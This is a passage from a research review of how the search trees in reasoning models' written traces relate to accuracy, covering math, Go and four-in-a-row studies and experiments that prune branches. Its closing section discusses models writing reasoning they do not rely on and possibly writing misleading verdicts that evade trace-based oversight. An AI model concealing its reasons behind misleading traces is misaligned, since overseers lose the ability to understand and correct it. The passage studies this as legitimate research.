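|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 73.1% | 78.4% | 5.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 65.0% | 69.8% | 4.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 60.0% | 72.5% | 12.5 |
| All four together | 66.4% | 71.0% | 4.6 |

The average gain is 5.6 points, but some of it may have little to do with the tree's structure. The network's input for each node includes the number of tokens so far and the thought's position in the trace, so the network also has information about length. It can also learn complicated relationships, whereas the length classifier can only apply a single cutoff. A fairer baseline would give the network the same nodes and token counts but shuffle the edges between nodes.

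The comparison also doesn't control for difficulty, and another experiment in the paper suggests that this matters. Using trees from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the same kind of network could tell MATH responses from GPQA responses 83.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% when using length. If a classifier can tell from a tree what kind of problem the model was working on, it can do better than chance just by learning which kinds are hard. That would fit the large gain on MMLU-Pro, which mixes many subjects.

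### Too much branching and too little

Jiang and colleagues then used a program that finds the lines in a tree with the most influence on the classifier's prediction. From the lines it highlighted in wrong responses, they identified four error patterns:

- over-branching: many explorations or checks start from a single node
- step redundancy: many thoughts belong to the same step
- direct reasoning: the trace goes straight from one step to a much deeper one with hardly any branching
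- skipped thinking: the trace jumps over several steps without the reasoning that should connect them

Over-branching and step redundancy are forms of too much search, while direct reasoning and skipped thinking are forms of too little. A rule such as "fewer branches are better" would therefore miss errors that come from too little search. A straight path is expected on a problem within the model's ability, but on a harder problem it may mean that the model failed to detect a mistake.

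The evidence for the individual patterns is limited. Jiang and colleagues report how often each occurs in 100 wrong responses, which doesn't show how much rarer it is in correct ones. The highlighted lines also show what the classifier based its prediction on, which may not be why the model failed. Some trees look sound even though the model misread the question or miscalculated, and some correct answers come from guessing or brute force.

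Their best test of structure holds difficulty constant by choosing among ten responses to the same problem. On MATH, choosing the response with the highest tree score gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B an accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 56.7% for choosing the shortest response. So the trees contain some information beyond the difficulty of the problem. But an ordinary majority vote among the ten answers reached 80.4%. Weighting the votes by tree score raised this to 82.5%, apparently a difference of two problems out of 97. For QwQ-32B, the weighting changed nothing.

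### Comparing traces of the same problem

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, built their whole study around comparisons within a problem. They used 300 competition mathematics questions from a collection called HARP and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, and generated 16 traces per question from each of ten models. Their main measure is

failed-step fraction = nodes in failed attempts ÷ all nodes

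Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off, draws each trace as a graph and colours the failed attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes in those attempts. An attempt counts as failed if the model that wrote the trace abandoned it, whether or not the reasoning was wrong, so a trace that pursues one mistaken idea to the end can score 0. In the invented trace, eight of the twelve nodes lead only to 26 or 31, so the fraction is about 0.67. The search waste ratio for Go problems is similar, but unlike the failed-step fraction, it requires knowing the correct answer, in this case the first move.

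All of Claude's graphs were valid code, but it may still have coloured some nodes wrongly. Colouring errors would normally weaken a correlation with accuracy, but they could also strengthen it, because Claude reads the whole trace and might mark more attempts as failed when the ending sounds uncertain.

To control for difficulty, Feng and colleagues subtract each question's average from the scores of its 16 traces, do the same for correctness, and correlate the differences. Suppose a model gets an easy question right 12 times out of 16, with an average failed-step fraction of 0.2, and a hard one right 4 times, with an average of 0.5. A plain correlation would reflect the difference in difficulty between the two questions. After the subtraction, a trace with a fraction of 0.5 on the hard question counts as average, and the correlation depends only on whether traces below their question's average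 were right more often than traces above it. Questions that the model always or never gets right drop out.

With this control, a lower failed-step fraction correlated with higher accuracy for all ten models on both sets of questions. Shorter traces and those with less review of earlier steps also tended to be more accurate, but less consistently. On the mathematics questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate when it reviewed more. The correlations were clearest on the harder mathematics questions, perhaps because easy ones can be solved in many different ways.

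The depth of the first failed step in the graph made little difference to success. But for nearly all models, mathematics traces with more steps on the shortest path from problem to answer were more accurate. Successful trees had little abandoned work, but they weren't especially shallow.

Comparing traces for the same question removes the effect of the question's difficulty, but a model can still have more trouble in one trace than in another. If it misreads a condition at the start, it may run into contradictions, abandon several attempts and finish with a wrong answer. The misreading would then have caused both the failed branches and the wrong answer.

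### Selecting traces and editing them

Feng and colleagues therefore ran two experiments, which they present as evidence of a causal effect. In one, they generated 64 responses to each problem and chose the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this improved accuracy over a random choice by roughly 5 to 13% according to the results section, or up to 10% according to the introduction. Choosing by length or by the amount of reviewing gave smaller gains for most models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which labelled the failed attempts, was the weakest of these models at mathematics, so its labels probably didn't just reflect which answers were right.

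This makes the failed-step fraction useful for prediction, but the experiment doesn't test whether failed steps cause wrong answers, because it selects among traces without changing them. Random choice is also an easy baseline to beat, and the results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that a majority vote would have been much harder.

In the other experiment, Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, cut each one off after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They then repeated this with the failed branch removed, and again with a short summary in its place.

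| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Summary instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning, even after the model has backtracked. This comparison is much better evidence of an effect than the correlations, since the question and the earlier text are the same in both conditions.

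The size of the effect is less certain because all of these traces ended in a wrong answer. Cutting off a later part of such a trace gives the model another chance to answer correctly, whatever that part contained. Removing an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from this second chance. The experiment also needs a version with correct traces, where removing a failed branch could do harm by letting the model repeat the mistake.

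For DeepSeek-R1, replacing a failed branch with a summary preserved most of the gain from removing it, so the harm apparently came mainly from the full text rather than from the information that an approach had failed. For GPT-OSS-120B's first failed branch, the summary was hardly better than the full text, possibly because some of the rejected approaches were viable. A summary would repeat the mistaken rejection, while removing the branch would let the model try the approach again.

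### When more exploration helps

If failed branches are harmful, a good trace should contain few of them. This rule doesn't fit the 24 Game well, because a player usually has to try several combinations, most of which fail.

Models can reach similar accuracy with search trees of quite different shapes. Zeng and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with Grok 3 Mini Beta, which had similar accuracy on both the 24 Game and MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1 tried more solutions and spread them more widely, while Grok stayed closer to its previous attempt and had a slightly higher success rate per attempt.

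They also compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On the 24 Game, both kinds of model had about the same success rate per attempt, but the reasoning models solved more puzzles because they made more attempts and varied them more. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, five attempts would solve 41% of puzzles and twenty would solve 88%, provided the model recognizes a right answer when it finds one.

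To see which measures matter most, Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from six of them. On MATH-500 it was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 69.3% for always guessing the more common outcome, and nearly all of its predictive power came from the success rate. This is almost circular, because a MATH-500 trace often contains only one or two attempts, so the share of correct attempts is almost enough to tell whether the final answer is correct. On the 24 Game, the classifier reached 79.8%, against a baseline of 67.7%, and one of the two most important measures was jump distance, the average distance in the tree between successive attempts. Jump distance doesn't depend on the right answer, so this result is more informative about the search.

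Zeng and colleagues then used jump distance to choose answers without an answer key. They generated three responses to each 24 Game puzzle and kept the one with the largest jump distance. In a separate test, they used jump distance to choose among four prompts that encourage exploration.

| Model | Choice | Baseline | By jump distance | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | answer | 76% (majority vote) | 82% | 7.9% |
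| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | answer | 77% (majority vote) | 84% | 9.1% |
| QwQ-32B | prompt | 73% (default prompt) | 78% | 6.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | prompt | 76% (default prompt) | 82% | 7.9% |

The gains of 6.8 to 9.1% are relative and equal 5 to 7 percentage points. A program could check which of the three answers makes 24, so the result matters mainly as a test of the measure. The prompt experiment is weaker because all four candidate prompts were meant to encourage exploration, so any of them might have beaten the default. Comparing the selected prompt with the average of the four would show what the selection added.

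This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, since a trace that jumps between distant attempts will usually contain more failed branches, but the difference probably comes from the tasks. Early reasoning models often failed at the 24 Game by giving up and declaring a puzzle impossible, and choosing the trace with wider exploration would tend to avoid those answers. A competition problem usually has only a few sensible approaches, so many failed attempts more likely mean that the model is not making progress.

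### How training changes the tree

If a particular shape caused success, models that learned it should also become more accurate. Zeng and colleagues found little support for this when they studied distillation, in which a smaller model trains on a larger model's traces. They measured how similar Qwen2.5-14B's traces were to those of its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, before and after distillation.

| Similarity to DeepSeek-R1 | Before | After |
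|---|---|---|
| Tree, 24 Game | 0.360 | 0.426 |
| Tree, MATH-500 | 0.715 | 0.728 |
| Jumps, 24 Game | 0.873 | 0.905 |
| Jumps, MATH-500 | 0.771 | 0.878 |

All four values rose, most clearly for the pattern of jumps on MATH-500. The distilled models explored, verified and backtracked more, but the share of successful attempts did not improve. The researchers also put up to three of DeepSeek-R1's traces into the prompts of two ordinary models. With more examples, the models' jumps became more like DeepSeek-R1's, but their accuracy on MATH-500 did not consistently improve.

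Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without constraining the shape of the search. Zeng and colleagues measured two small models at four points during this training. On the 24 Game, Qwen3-1.7B's jump distance and success rate both increased. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B's success rate increased while its jump distance fell. Zeng and colleagues conclude that training moves a model towards the kind of search that suits the task, with wide exploration for the 24 Game and more focused search for MATH-500.

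This is plausible, but the models differed in size between the two tasks, so the difference may not come from the tasks alone. Responses also couldn't exceed 2,048 tokens, which might have favored a narrow search on longer problems. A change in shape that accompanies higher accuracy may also be a by-product of greater skill. For example, a model that has learned more algebra needs fewer attempts, so its tree shrinks.

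### Effort on the right branch in Go

The TsuGO benchmark from Bai and colleagues comes closer to measuring the quality of the search, because the correct first move of each Go problem is known. The main test has 600 problems, 200 at each of three levels. In one condition, the model chooses from four first moves, and in the other it finds one on its own. An answer counts as correct if its first move is correct.

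Two ordinary search programs provide a comparison, each with a budget of 200 trials per problem. Plain Monte Carlo tree search estimates how good a move is by playing out many continuations, and gradually plays out more continuations of the moves that do well. KataGo also searches a tree, but it uses a neural network trained on Go to estimate which moves and positions are promising.

| Accuracy with → without options | Easy | Medium | Hard |
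|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0% → 27.8% | 28.4% → 11.0% | 34.0% → 4.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 40.0% → 21.0% | 33.0% → 19.0% |
| Plain tree search | 33.0% → 5.0% | 32.0% → 1.0% | 22.0% → 1.0% |
| KataGo | 97.0% → 49.0% | 75.0% → 46.0% | 58.0% → 43.0% |

Some of the drop is due to guessing, which gives about 25% with four options and much less on an open board. If Kimi-K2.5 knew the answer to 36% of the easy problems and guessed the rest, it would score 52% with options. By that estimate, only about 8 of the 24 points it lost without the options were a drop in real ability, from 36% to 27.8%. Many of the medium and hard scores with options are so close to 25% that they show little ability.

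Without options, Gemini beat KataGo on the easy problems. This probably doesn't mean Gemini reads Go positions better. KataGo could pick any legal move on the board, so it may sometimes have chosen a valuable move elsewhere, which would count as wrong.

The size and depth of a search tree can be poor indicators of success. On the easy problems without options, plain tree search built trees of about 7,800 nodes, with up to 47 continuations from one position, and reached an average depth of 4.8 moves. Kimi-K2.5 reached the same depth with 25 nodes and was right more than five times as often. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking built trees similar to Kimi's (27 nodes and a depth of 5.1), but its accuracy was only 15.8%.

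These problems usually have only one first move that works, or a few equivalent ones. Searching any other move can at best show that it fails, and searching deeper only adds detail. To establish that the right move works, a player has to check it against the opponent's best replies. A model that spreads 25 nodes evenly over six first moves has about four for each, which is rarely enough to check several replies.

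When given four options, Kimi-K2.5 came close to splitting its nodes evenly among them. It put 33% of its nodes under the correct move on easy problems and 28% on hard ones, compared with 25% for an even split. KataGo spent 52% of its trials on the correct move in the hard problems. Without options, Kimi's share under the correct move on the hard problems fell to 8%, compared with 33% for KataGo.

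The share of effort spent on the correct move doesn't fully explain accuracy, though. On easy problems without options, Kimi put 18% of its nodes under the correct move and Qwen 16%, even though the two models were far apart in accuracy. They differed more in how often they looked at the correct move first, which Kimi did in 18% of problems and Qwen in 7%.

This suggests that knowledge of Go explains much of the connection between effort and success. A player who recognizes the key point will look at it early, spend time on it and then play it. Forcing a weaker player to spend longer on the same point might help much less. Bai and colleagues also found other kinds of failure in the traces, such as misread coordinates and models that lost track of the stones. A model working from the wrong position can concentrate on the right move and still misjudge it.

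### Tree size in 2026 frontier models

Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Capable yet Parsimonious*. They applied an adapted version of LCoT2Tree to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models on 80 recent competition problems. They call this set MATH, but it is unrelated to MATH-500. The table gives the medians of the trees' maximum width, maximum depth and node count.

| Model | Width | Depth | Nodes | Accuracy |
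|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 11 | 27 | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12 | 11 | 60 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 12 | 96 | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28.5 | 13 | 136 | 81.3% |

These figures describe elicited reasoning, which may differ from the models' native reasoning. Luo and colleagues could not compare the two directly for these models, and they caution that the elicited text may not reflect what the models compute.

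The more accurate models had smaller and narrower trees, while depth hardly varied. The depths are similar partly because the method ties depth to the steps of the solution sketch, and solutions to the same problem tend to have a similar number of steps. Width and node count differ considerably, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that Astra finds a productive path earlier and needs less trial and error.

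Astra may also write down less of its reasoning. In matched excerpts, it skips routine algebra and uses facts without stating them, so it could have considered and dropped some alternatives without mentioning them. A narrow tree would then reflect terse writing as well as a direct search.

Tree size also varies widely across problems. For Claude Opus 4.8, the middle half of the trees ranges from about 29 to 220 nodes, a wider gap than that between the median trees of Astra and Sonnet 5. On a quarter of the problems, Opus produced trees about as small as Astra's median tree. The medians don't show whether those were the problems Opus got right or just the easy ones.

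## Whether the written search determines the answer

A tree can predict success even if the written search doesn't affect the model's answer. A model may write a tidier analysis when it would have chosen the right move anyway. Researchers can test whether the search determines the answer by comparing the tree with the move the model chose, or by changing the text and checking whether the move changes. Chen and colleagues did both with their four-in-a-row traces.

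### More candidates, more wins

Each pair of the 27 models played four games, 1,404 in all. Among the 14 models with readable traces, those with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort, and at the higher level it built larger trees and won more. Its weights were the same at both levels, so the extra reasoning probably caused the improvement, but the comparison doesn't show which part of that reasoning helped.

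The trees were shallow, with a maximum depth that averaged 1.78 plies across models and ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. A tree of depth 1 contains moves the model could play but no replies by the opponent. The true average may be a little higher, because the extractor records some planned sequences as alternative first moves.

When Chen and colleagues predicted win rate from both breadth at the root and maximum depth, breadth was a significant predictor (p = 0.0025) and depth was not (p = 0.82). The analysis can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because it covered only 14 models and those that searched more broadly also tended to search deeper. It makes sense that breadth matters in this game, since a player who overlooks the one square that blocks a line of three loses on the next turn, and a longer list of candidates is more likely to include that square.

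### Minimax on a small tree

The next question is how the models get from a tree to a move. The textbook method is minimax backup, which passes values up from the bottom of the tree. In this invented example, higher numbers are better for the model:

- Current position
  - Move A, immediate value 6
    - reply A1, value 1
    - reply A2, value 5
  - Move B, immediate value 4
    - reply B1, value 3
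    - reply B2, value 4

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the model, so A is worth 1 and B is worth 3. The model should therefore play B, although A looks better at first. In a deeper tree, each position takes the highest value among the positions that can follow it when it is the model's turn, and the lowest when it is the opponent's.

The immediate values come from a formula that scores a position by its patterns. It counts each player's pairs, threes and fours in a row, adds a bonus for pieces near the centre, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. Chen and colleagues kept this formula the same and compared four rules for using it:

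| Rule | How it values a move | A | B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-tree | minimax over everything in the tree | 1 | 3 | B |
| Myopic | immediate value only | 6 | 4 | A |
| Discounted, with a weight of 0.2 on deeper nodes | 80% immediate value, 20% value from below | 5.0 | 3.8 | A |
| No-tree | immediate value, for every legal move on the board | 6 | 4 | A, unless an unlisted move scores higher |

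The discounted rule is the myopic rule at a weight of 0 and the full-tree rule at a weight of 1. In the example, the preferred option changes from A to B when the weight rises above 0.5.

Each rule then turns values into probabilities, so that a move worth 2 more than its only alternative gets a probability of 88%. The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 88%, while the full-tree rule gives it 12%. Chen and colleagues adjusted the formula's weights separately for each rule and each language model, then checked which rule gave the highest probability to the moves the model played.

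### The myopic rule fits best

The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for every model with enough usable turns (all but Llama-3.3-70B). On turns where only one of the two rules predicted the move correctly, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. When the discounted rule's weight for deeper nodes was left free, it fell to nearly zero.

All three rules that use the tree also beat the no-tree rule, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the trees carry information about the decision. That advantage is partly built in, because the extraction prompt tells GPT-5 to include the move the model finally plays, and the analysis drops turns where that move is missing from the tree. If a tree lists five moves and the board has 25 empty squares, a random pick from the tree is right one time in five instead of one in 25, even if the other four moves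 are arbitrary.

The comparison between the myopic and full-tree rules doesn't have this problem, since both choose from the same list. But "myopic" is a little misleading. The formula counts the opponent's threes in a row, so it gives a lower score to a move that leaves such a threat open, without examining the reply that would complete it. A model that writes "if I don't block, they win at (0,3)" is searching two plies ahead, but the myopic rule can still predict its block.

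The full-tree rule can also overvalue moves when the tree is incomplete. Suppose the model in the example names a third move, C, with an immediate value of 3.5, but writes no replies to it. The full-tree rule leaves C's value at 3.5 and ranks it above both A and B only because the model never looked for a reply. Models presumably look for replies mainly to the moves they are most likely to choose, so this rule would tend to penalize those moves. A player who used lookahead sensibly would assume that C has a good reply too. That player's moves would also fit the full-tree rule badly, and none of the four rules describes such a player.

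Chen and colleagues ran a recovery analysis, in which they generated moves from a known rule and checked whether the fitting identified it. They also tested other sets of patterns. These checks address whether the fitting confuses the four rules and whether its results depend on particular patterns, but they can't detect a rule outside those four.

### Removing branches from the text

The pruning experiment avoids these problems because it doesn't require a theory of how the model combines values. The researchers deleted paragraphs from a trace, gave the shortened trace back to the model, and recorded whether it played a different move. The model had to answer immediately, so it could not redo the deleted analysis.

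In every condition, they removed the closing paragraphs in which the model confirms its choice, since it could otherwise just repeat them. They then removed all the paragraphs about the chosen move, or all those about the unchosen move with the largest branch, and restored them in stages. For Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, the move changed this often:

| What remained of the branch | Chosen move | Largest unchosen move |
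|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| Depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Depth-1 and deeper paragraphs | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Removing the chosen branch changed the move in 32.0 to 60.2% of turns, while removing the largest unchosen branch changed it in at most 1.2%. Restoring the depth-1 paragraphs lowered the first rate to between 2.5 and 4.5%, and restoring deeper ones made little more difference. Results were similar for all three models. Removing only the closing paragraphs changed the move in 2.1% of turns, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

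So the text does influence the move, but it's less clear which part of the text matters. Once the chosen branch is removed, the rest of the trace is mostly about other moves, and the model may pick one of those just because it appears there. Restoring a single sentence that names the missing move without evaluating it would show how much of the effect comes from the mention alone.

In 40 to 68% of turns, the model played the same move without the branch. The opening paragraphs, where the model describes the board and looks for threats, stay in the trace and may be enough to suggest the move. The model may also have found the move directly from the position.

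### What a depth-1 paragraph can contain

Chen and colleagues conclude that only the shallowest evaluation of each move drives the choice. This depends on depth-1 paragraphs containing only shallow evaluation, and the labelling method doesn't guarantee that. It assigns a paragraph to a depth by the moves it mentions, whatever reasoning led to it. Here is an invented branch:

> What about (2,4)?
>
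> If I play (2,4), they have to block at (2,5). Then I play (1,4) and have two ways to win.
>
> So (2,4) looks very strong.

The opening and closing paragraphs mention only the model's own next move, so they count as depth 1. The middle paragraph mentions moves at three depths, and the experiment never restores paragraphs that mix depths. The restored text would therefore read "What about (2,4)? So (2,4) looks very strong", and the model would very likely play (2,4). But the model may have originally judged (2,4) strong because of the lookahead in the missing middle paragraph.

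This case is plausible because the labelling prompt has a category for paragraphs that close a branch with a verdict, and its example is a sentence saying that a move looks strong or weak for some reason. The same applies to unchosen moves, where a restored "this loses" can substitute for the line of play that showed the move was losing.

The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that the model doesn't need to reread the deeper lookahead when it gives its answer, provided the paragraphs about its own move are still there. People can also answer without rereading a long calculation if they have written down the result. Whether the lookahead shaped the verdict in the first place remains open.

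The model fitting gives some reason to think that the verdicts usually didn't reflect minimax over the written replies. If they had, the full-tree rule should have predicted more of the moves. But that rule has difficulty with incomplete trees, which weakens the argument. It is plausible that models write deep lookahead and then fail to act on it, but these two results don't establish that.

Several follow-up tests could show whether the written search determines the answer. The labels already identify paragraphs that close a branch, so the researchers could restore the depth-1 paragraphs without those paragraphs. They could also cut the trace just before a verdict, change the lookahead so that it ends in a loss, and let the model write the verdict. If the model still called the move strong, the lookahead would clearly have no effect on the verdict.

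### The comparison with human players

Chen and colleagues contrast their models with people, who are said to look four to six plies ahead in the same game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) inferred that range from the moves people played. They fitted a search program to each player's choices and measured the length of its best line, the sequence of strongest moves for both sides in the program's tree.

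van Opheusden and colleagues themselves warn against reading the number too literally. It contradicts what players said about their own planning, and the later moves in the line represent only loose plans. The program also stops searching at random, often well after its choice has settled, and it gives lower depths with a more sensible stopping rule. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which reuses the fitted model, sets it to 636 rounds of search per move to match the human data, for a depth of about 5. Nobody would say or write that much about one move.

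The figure of 1.78 plies, by contrast, is based only on what a model wrote. A fair comparison would use the same method for people and models, for example by fitting the search program to the language models' moves or extracting trees from transcripts of people thinking aloud while they play.

The human evidence shows that people plan to some extent. The fitted program predicted how long they thought and where they looked, and its estimated search depth fell under time pressure. But the evidence only partly supports the claim that human skill depends mainly on deep search. Over five sessions, players gained about 90 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

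### Why models might ignore their own lookahead

Chen and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be partly true. The network may be unable to pass values up a tree whose parts are scattered across a long text. It may have learned another way to choose, such as reacting to the most obvious threat. Or it may have learned to give little weight to its own predictions of distant positions.

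Giving little weight to the deeper parts of a written search would be sensible if the predicted positions are often wrong. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) includes two tic-tac-toe traces in which a model miscounts the pieces on the board and still plays an optimal move. In one, it also writes out a conditional plan for both players. If a model can't describe the current board correctly, its prediction of the board three plies later is an even worse basis for a decision. Two hand-picked traces don't show how common these errors are, but researchers could test the idea by inserting the correct board after every simulated move and checking whether deeper text then has more influence on the move played.

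It seems less likely that models are completely unable to use written search. Schultz and colleagues trained models to write search trees for chess, Connect Four and other games, and report that search-based planning can make a language model play considerably better. The ability may depend on training that ordinary reasoning models don't get. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that training should reward models for using deep lookahead, not merely for producing more of it.

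They name two main limits of their study: it covers a single game, and its fitted rules all depend on one formula for valuing positions. Four-in-a-row may also suit myopic play unusually well, since a player can predict much of what happens next by counting open lines. Most states in the 24 Game have no such shortcut, so a model that ignored everything below the first move would have little basis for choosing that move.

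### Other tests of whether traces cause answers

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) sets a demanding standard for saying that a trace causes an answer. Changing a relevant step should change the answer in a systematic way, and an equal amount of computation without that content should not have the same effect. The model should also settle on its answer as the text develops, not earlier in its internal states. The pruning experiment meets part of this standard by showing that deleting one branch matters far more than deleting another. However, it doesn't replace the deleted text with filler of the same length or check when the model settled on its move.

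Some studies insert text instead of deleting it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted hints in the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and compared the answers with those from untouched traces, using 45,000 responses to 50 questions. It concluded that traces influence answers but that models do not disclose this. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaced traces in navigation tasks. In one version, the new traces described the scene correctly but reasoned to a wrong direction, and they worsened decisions almost as much as a fixed, unrelated trace did. These results show that models follow text placed in their traces, but not that they needed the text they would have written themselves.

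Other papers estimate how much individual steps affect the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives each step a score for this effect. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, only 6.4% of steps on AIME problems scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Even steps in which a model appears to check its own work could have almost no effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signs that the first and last steps have special influence.

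*Thought Anchors* (2025) regenerates a trace many times from a given sentence onwards and measures how much the final answers shift. This method would suit the problem of verdicts because the model keeps writing, so an early sentence can affect the answer through the conclusions it leads to. Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty affected the answers more than sentences that carry out a calculation. This resembles the four-in-a-row result, where proposing a move seems to matter more than working out what follows. But a calculation often has only one sensible result, so regenerating it changes little even if the answer depends on it.

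*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) looks for the point in a trace where the model settles on its answer. It cuts the trace after each sentence, asks the model for an answer, and records whether the model is confident and whether it already gives its eventual answer. In four-in-a-row, this method could show whether a model has settled on a move before it writes any lookahead. If it usually has, the verdict in a depth-1 paragraph can't depend much on the deeper text.

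### When the trace is wrong and the answer is right

Other studies train models on traces that a program can check. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) finds many cases where a model trained to solve mazes by writing out an A\* search gives a correct path after an invalid search. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that models trained on searches from other mazes solved new mazes about as well as models trained on the right searches. A tree extracted from such a trace might match the trace exactly but describe a search unrelated to the path.

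This doesn't hold for every task. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tried the same swap with grade-school mathematics problems. On problems with 15 operations, models trained on traces from other problems answered 20% correctly, compared with 25% for models trained without traces. When the researchers instead scrambled the first 30% of each correct trace, accuracy was still 75%. The content of the trace clearly mattered, perhaps because each result in a word problem depends on earlier ones, whereas a network may be able to find a path through a maze more directly.

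But even in models trained on correct traces, the share of correct answers with an invalid trace rose from 0.5% to 31.6% as the problems grew longer. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the written steps produced it, especially on hard problems.

### What this means for oversight

People who oversee AI systems sometimes read traces to find out why a model acted as it did. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a trace as a transparent record of the model's deliberation. They argue that if a model can write a structured search without relying on it, oversight based only on traces may miss what drives the model's behaviour. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* raises the same concern about monitoring. It describes self-checks that the model writes but does not rely on, and these illustrate the danger because a reader will naturally trust an answer more after seeing the model check it.

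The warning is justified, but the pruning results show that some of the text is informative. Removing the paragraphs about the chosen move changed the decision in a third to more than half of turns, so a reader who wants to know what influenced the model has reason to look at the options it named and its verdicts on them. The long lines of play between the options and the verdicts deserve less trust as explanations. These results come from models playing to win a board game, and a model that conceals its reasons might write misleading verdicts too.
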